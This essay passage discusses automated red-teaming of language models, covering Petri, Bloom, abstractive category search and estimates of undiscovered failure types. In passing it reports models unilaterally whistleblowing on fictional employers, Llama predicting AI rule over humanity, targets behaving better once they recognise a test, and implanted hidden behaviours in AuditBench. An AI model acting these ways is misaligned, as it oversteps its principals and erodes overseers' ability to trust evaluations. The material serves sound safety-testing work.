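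Cost is the other obstacle. If generating and checking a proof attempt cost ten cents, 30,000 attempts would cost $3,000. In their execution study, Si and colleagues paid each researcher $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or about $2,700 per project. At that rate, 30,000 projects would cost about $80 million. A laboratory that can afford ten experiments needs much better odds for each one, and must get them from expert judgment, cheap pilot studies or a more varied list of candidates.

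Published successes also make the odds look better than they are. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI, who said in August 2026 that the company had tried other major problems without success and that the model wasn't posing interesting new conjectures. The Unique Games proof followed in October, but both it and the unit-distance counterexample answered questions that people had posed. Proof checkers can confirm answers, but they don't help with choosing questions.

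### When many researchers consult the same models

A model's suggestion may be new to one researcher but have reached hundreds of others the same week. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 19 studies of creative work done with AI and found that AI use made results more alike across users, by a small but statistically significant amount. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous*, a conference paper on the same analysis, reports a difference of 0.334 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI-assisted result would be more similar to its peers than an unassisted result is to its own about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference.

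The effect is much smaller than the gaps between models and people in many earlier comparisons, presumably because people choose among suggestions and add their own ideas. The studies cover creative work in general, so they can't show how much research has converged. A small effect could still matter in a field where thousands of people ask similar questions. Research groups can reduce it by starting from problems and data that others don't have.

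### A procedure for a research group

Suppose a group has three months to find a way to keep a cheap air-quality sensor accurate as it ages. It could first write ten starting points, drawn from its failure records, users' complaints and methods in neighbouring fields. These should be broad directions, such as "use the sensor's own temperature readings", not finished ideas. Some prompts could also ask for a particular kind of change, such as replacing one component or separating two causes of error, to counter models' tendency to combine things. Chen and colleagues didn't test such prompts, so the group should check whether they help.

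The group then asks for 30 ideas from each starting point, in lists, and splits the requests between two strong models if it has access to them. That gives 300 ideas for very little money. Asking the models to make the same ideas bolder would probably add less than writing another starting point.

People or a model should remove duplicates by grouping ideas that would work the same way, rather than by applying a fixed similarity threshold, and a person should check a sample of the groups. This might leave 70 distinct ideas. If the last hundred ideas added almost no new ones, the researchers need new starting points. The next section explains how to estimate how many distinct ideas have not yet appeared.

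Someone who knows the field then searches for the closest existing work on each idea, looking for the same method under another name, as in the copied proposals described earlier. This might leave 40 ideas. If a paper contains an argument that an idea can't work, it's worth reading that argument before dropping the idea.

Forty ideas are too many to test fully, and ratings are a poor way to find the best one. The group can discard the clearly unworkable ideas, then choose 15 of the rest at random, including at least one from each starting point that still has any. Before running a two-day pilot of each idea, the group writes down what result would count as failure. It then runs a full test of the two most promising ideas on sensors not used in the pilots, because the best of 15 small experiments will usually look better than it really is. The group should also record the failed pilots so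 that nobody generates and tests the same ideas again next year.

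## Using models to find unanticipated failures

Before releasing a model, a developer needs to find out how it fails, including in ways nobody has thought to check. Developers call this search *red-teaming*. People once wrote most of the tests, but models can now write them, hold the test conversations and score the results, so developers can run far more of them. However, if the model writing the tests keeps reusing a few ideas, most of the tests will check for the same few problems.

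### From generated questions to rewards for variety

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) describes the basic arrangement. One model writes questions, the model under test (the *target*) answers them, and a classifier flags the bad answers. This method found tens of thousands of failures, including offensive replies, leaked training data and answers that wrongly sent users to real phone numbers. The paper presents the method as a complement to manual testing and does not claim that it finds every critical oversight.

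A generator rewarded only for causing failures has little incentive to find new kinds once it has found one. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) therefore adds a reward for tests unlike those the generator has already written. Alex Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI published a method the same year that also rewards variety.

The curiosity paper also asked people without special training to write tests. None of them got a reply that the classifier rated more than 50% likely to be toxic. The paper takes this as a sign that automated methods find failures people overlook, but one of its own examples weakens that conclusion. The generator asked Llama 2 how to tell whether a cat is a good friend, and Llama 2 politely replied that cats can't be friends with humans because they aren't sentient. The classifier rated this reply 99% likely to be toxic. The reply is silly,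 but few readers would call it toxic. Rewarding a generator for unfamiliar tests can evidently lead it to unfamiliar classifier errors, so someone has to read the failures before counting them.

### Evidence that test generators repeat themselves

Most of the evidence for mode collapse comes from stories, metaphors, single words and research ideas. Test scenarios are also open-ended writing, so it is reasonable to expect the same repetition in them, but this is an inference. Rios-Sialer argues that a model that suppresses rare outputs loses the cases with the highest stakes, such as the edge cases that determine whether self-driving cars are safe. This argument explains why gaps in testing would matter, but it doesn't measure those gaps.

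The inference could fail because many test generators receive the target's responses. That feedback may push a generator away from its first ideas or keep it close to whatever worked first.

*PersonaTeaming* (2025) examined the successful prompts from an existing automated method and found that their most frequent keywords mostly reflected one style, historical scenarios. Having the generator write from the point of view of expert testers raised its success rate by about 45%, to 16%, and made its prompts more diverse on all three diversity metrics. Personas of ordinary users also increased diversity but lowered the success rate below the original method's. The diversity metrics measure only the prompts, so they can't show whether the personas exposed more kinds of failure.

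The choice of model to write the tests also affects what gets tested. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool that writes many tests for one behaviour the researcher chooses. In one of its experiments, different models wrote questions to test for political bias. GPT-5's questions were largely neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model. Extra reasoning hardly changed the mix.

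Results also depend on which model conducts the conversation. In one experiment, Gupta and colleagues instructed a target model to become steadily more cheerful during a conversation. On a 10-point scale for this behaviour, the altered target scored about 6 points higher than the normal one when other models ran the conversations, but only about 1 point higher when GPT-5 did. A team that used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the behaviour was absent.

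Bloom has a setting for how varied its tests are. At 0.2, a set of 50 tests consists of ten scenarios, each with four variations. A judge model that didn't know the setting gave higher diversity scores to sets with higher settings, so the setting works as intended. These scores don't show how the scenarios compare with the range of situations real users create.

Variations on a scenario add less information than new scenarios. If the results of five variations on one scenario have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, they provide as much information as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent tests. Ten such groups, or 50 tests in total, are then equivalent to about 17 independent tests for estimating how often the behaviour occurs. For discovering new kinds of failure, they may be little better than ten independent tests.

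### Searching categories of ordinary requests

*Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi et al., 2026) looks for everyday requests that lead a model to break its developer's principles. Fixed sets of test prompts are too small to catch rare failures, while methods that optimise a single prompt tend to find wording that no real user would type. The paper therefore searches over categories of request, such as requests in Chinese about family roles.

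To keep the categories realistic, the researchers began with 1.4 million user requests from public datasets. Claude 3.7 Sonnet described each request in ten short statements about its topic, tone, style and format. The researchers then trained one model to produce combinations of such statements and another to write requests that fit a combination. To score a category, they generated 16 requests, collected the target model's answers and averaged the ratings from a reward model trained to recognise violations of one principle.

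They tried two ways of searching. The first uses reinforcement learning to train the category generator to produce higher-scoring categories. The second keeps the worst exchanges found so far and has a language model identify what the requests have in common. It then tests related categories, made by dropping some of the shared features, along with random categories.

Rahn and colleagues tested seven models against 12 principles, though not in every combination. In every comparison with random sampling, both methods found a worse category with the same number of requests to the target (102,400). For the principle against advocating AI supremacy, the worst category for Llama 3.1 8B scored 11.7 with reinforcement learning, 10.9 with the second method and 2.9 with random sampling. The units are arbitrary, so scores can only be compared within one principle.

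Some of the failures would have been hard to predict. When asked in Chinese for a timeline of technology over hundreds or thousands of years, Llama often predicted that AI would rule or eliminate humanity. Claude Sonnet 4 reminisced about a childhood in China when asked for an essay about the Spring Festival. A filter helped find such cases by giving the lowest score to any request that too openly invited bad behaviour.

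The main results count only the best category from each run, so they provide little information about variety. A search that found one bad category repeatedly would score as well as one that found twenty. Rahn and colleagues noticed that the second method converged quickly on categories that depended heavily on its starting point, so they combined 15 separate searches in each run. This is much like assigning different directions to research agents.

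The paper's main text presents five categories with sample exchanges, and all five involve requests for a list, a set number of items or a timeline. Perhaps a model that has to list ten items includes some it would otherwise leave out. The searches may also tend to converge on similar results. Counting the distinct kinds of violation across all the searches would help to distinguish between these explanations.

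### Auditing with Petri

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, explores a wider range of behaviour. A researcher writes a *seed*, a short instruction describing a situation to investigate. An auditor model plans the conversation, plays the user, simulates any software the target model can use, and can go back and try a different approach. A judge model then scores the transcript for traits such as deception.

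The first release tested 14 models with 111 seeds. Anthropic acknowledged that this was too few to explore many edge cases and that relying on current AI systems as auditors limits the tests. Even so, the tests produced some surprising results, including several models trying to report their fictional employers for wrongdoing, sometimes for harmless acts such as putting sugar in candy.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) increased the number of seeds to 181. People supply much of the variety at this stage. The recommended way to write seeds is to collect ideas from real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues, remove the redundant ones, and try drafts on a few models. Two auditor models each ran every seed once, and three judges scored each transcript. This gave 1,086 sets of scores per target from only 181 starting situations.

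Both releases report an average score for each trait but don't count distinct failures. Anthropic notes that the averages depend on the number of seeds that could bring out a trait, which is largely arbitrary. If 10 of 181 seeds give a model a chance to whistleblow and it does so fully in half, its average is 0.03. Adding 10 similar seeds would raise the average to 0.05 even though the model hasn't changed. The scores are therefore useful for comparing models on the same seeds but can't show how many kinds of failure remain.

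Making the tests more realistic can also reduce coverage. A target that recognises a test may behave better than it would in normal use, so Anthropic rewrote seeds and added a classifier that rejects implausible moves by the auditor. On Claude models, the two changes together reduced signs of recognition by a median of 47%, but they made some opportunities for misbehaviour so subtle that targets missed them. A lower rate of misbehaviour on those seeds may only mean that targets no longer notice the opportunity the seed was written to test.

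Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Anthropic handed development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs in May 2026. Petri's third version connects to Bloom, so a team can discover a behaviour with Petri and measure its frequency with Bloom. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists more than 170 built-in seeds, about as many as in January, so users who want wider coverage have to write more seeds.

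### The chance that the next test shows something new

A team can estimate how much its generator has left to find. Suppose it runs 1,000 tests, sorts the failures into types and finds 15 types that appeared exactly once. A method developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good gives

chance of a new type ≈ (types seen exactly once) / (number of tests) = 15 / 1,000 = 1.5%

This is because, if the order of the tests is arbitrary, any of the 1,000 could equally well have come last. A test in that position would have revealed a new type only if no other test showed the same type, which is true of 15 tests. The last test therefore had a 15 in 1,000 chance of revealing a new type, and the next one should have about the same chance.

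The figure doesn't show how many types remain unseen. Fifteen unseen types that each turn up in 1 of every 1,000 tests would give 1.5%, and so would 1,500 types that each turn up in 1 of every 100,000. The calculation also assumes the tests are independent samples from one unchanging generator, which isn't true of a search that uses earlier results to choose new tests. Like every count in this field, the result depends on how people decide whether two failures are of the same type.

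The biggest limitation is that the estimate depends on the generator as well as the target. If the generator never writes a test in which two people share an account, the tests won't reveal the failures that arise there, and the estimate could fall to 0.1% with all of them undiscovered. A low estimate may mean that the target has few failures left to find, or only that the generator has stopped producing new kinds of tests.

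Changing the source of the tests can help show whether few new failure types remain or the generator is missing them. If the next test has a 1.5% chance of revealing a new type, another 200 tests from the same generator should reveal about three. If 200 tests based on fresh seeds reveal 12, the old generator was missing many types. The same check works for research ideas. If 30 of 300 generated ideas appeared only once, the next idea has about a 10% chance of being new to the list. A much higher rate from new starting points would show that the old ones were limiting the search.

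### Forecasting rare behaviour

A deployed model receives far more requests than any test can include. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 requests has a 1% chance of appearing in 1,000 tests, but it would happen about 100 times in ten million real requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) addresses this problem. According to Anthropic's summary, it forecasts whether risks will occur after deployment, even from very limited test data.

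The method estimates how likely each test request is to produce a particular behaviour, even if none of the sampled answers shows it. It then measures how the highest of these probabilities rises with the number of requests, and extrapolates to larger numbers. For example, the riskiest of 100 requests might have a one in a million chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 might have a one in 100,000 chance. Extending this trend gives an estimate for the riskiest of a million requests.

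Forecasting can show that a known failure will become common at scale, but it can't reveal one that nobody has thought to look for. The method needs the probability of a specific behaviour, so someone has to name that behaviour first. The test requests also have to resemble those that users will send.

### Comparing two lists of failures

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals in one catch and counting the marks in a second. Two lists of failures allow the same calculation. Say one generator finds 60 types of failure, another finds 50, and 30 types are on both lists. The first generator found 30 of the second's 50 types, or 60%. If the second list is a fair sample of all the types that exist, the first generator has found about 60% of everything:

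total types ≈ (60 × 50) / 30 = 100

The two lists together contain 80 types, so about 20 remain unseen.

This estimate is too low when the generators tend to find the same types of failure. If their lists have 45 types in common instead of 30, the estimated total falls to (60 × 50)/45, or about 67. The combined lists contain 65 types, so only about two seem to be missing, but if the real total is still 100, 35 are missing.

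Even unrelated generators will tend to find the same easy failures, which is likely to inflate the overlap between their lists and make the estimated total too low. The estimate can also be far too high if one generator tests medical advice and the other tests coding, because their lists will share little. The two sources, such as a model and a group of experienced testers, should test the same areas but come up with tests in different ways.

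The published Petri and Abstractive Red-Teaming results don't include the overlap between lists from different generators, so we don't know how large the inflation is in practice. Studies of models' answers to questions give some indirect evidence.

### Different models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly from the three wrong options. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

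But random choice is too easy a baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people would probably cluster on them too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more agreement, with the models that missed a question choosing the same wrong option 87% of the time, and attributes much of it to attractive wrong options. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the majority vote didn't always select it.

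Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, includes a comparison with people. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of c, the panel is worth

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. Across three datasets, the models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 votes and human annotators to 4.0 to 5.8, so people also shared errors, but less than these models did. On the first dataset, the models were right only 91% of the time even when all nine agreed. Some of the errors may be reasonable minority readings, since many of the sentences were ambiguous.

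Correlations between pairs can also understate how often every model fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that all 67 models in a pool failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. The exact ratio is uncertain because 17 is a small count and an error in an answer key would make every model appear to fail. Still, a large panel of testers could share more blind spots than pairwise comparisons suggest.

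All of these studies examine answers to questions that someone else wrote, so they are most relevant to the judge in an automated test, which may accept a target's mistake because it would make the same one. Kim and colleagues observed this when they used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company. None of these studies measured whether two models also overlook the same situations when they write tests, though the similarity between models on open-ended prompts makes it likely.

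Choosing a judge from another company helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation c, the rate at which both accept one is

p₁p₂ + c × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two judges each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will accept a false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that only to 8.2%, while halving each judge's error rate at the original correlation reduces it to 4.2%.

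Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read a model's judgment from its internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, the rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. A team choosing a judge should therefore look first at accuracy on the task.

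Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to catch some shared errors without an answer key. Each judge separately assesses a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two judges accept both claims, they must share an error. The check misses cases in which both judges accept the false claim and reject the true one, so it gives only a lower bound on shared errors.

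### Supplying variety from outside the model

A repetitive generator does less harm if it doesn't have to choose what to test. Petri gets its situations from people, and Abstractive Red-Teaming gets its categories from real requests, so the model only has to work out the details.

People may overlook the same risks as their colleagues, and records of past use contain few examples of what people will do with a new capability. Public chat datasets also can't represent the private documents and software that a company's agents will handle.

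A third option is a grid. A bank testing an assistant could list six languages, ten topics, five kinds of customer and four lengths of conversation, and request a test for each of the 1,200 combinations. This prevents the generator from writing most of its tests about one common case, such as lost cards in English. If 1,200 tests are too many, the bank could cover every pair of values with far fewer, though at least 60. But Rahn and colleagues found that language, format and topic can combine to cause a failure, and a set that covers only pairs might miss such a case. A grid also can't include a dimension that nobody thought of.

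Structured tests can uncover problems that their designers didn't know about. According to Anthropic, one project generated more than 300,000 queries that forced models to trade one value against another, and found thousands of contradictions or ambiguities in developers' specifications for how their models should behave.

To find out whether any of these sources improves coverage, a team needs failures that it already knows about but hides from the testers. Anthropic describes AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours that researchers implanted for this purpose. What such a test measures depends on whether the tester knows what to look for. Bloom distinguished altered models from normal ones for nine of ten implanted quirks, but it had a description of each quirk. Its score therefore measures how well it confirms a suspected failure and is weak evidence of how well it would discover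 an unknown one.

Researchers have to think of the behaviours they implant, so reports from real use make a better check. If users report 40 types of failure in the six months after release, and the tests before release had found 22 of them, the tests covered 55% of the types users reported. The team can then examine the 18 it missed, write seeds for the situations where those failures occurred, and repeat the count after the next release.
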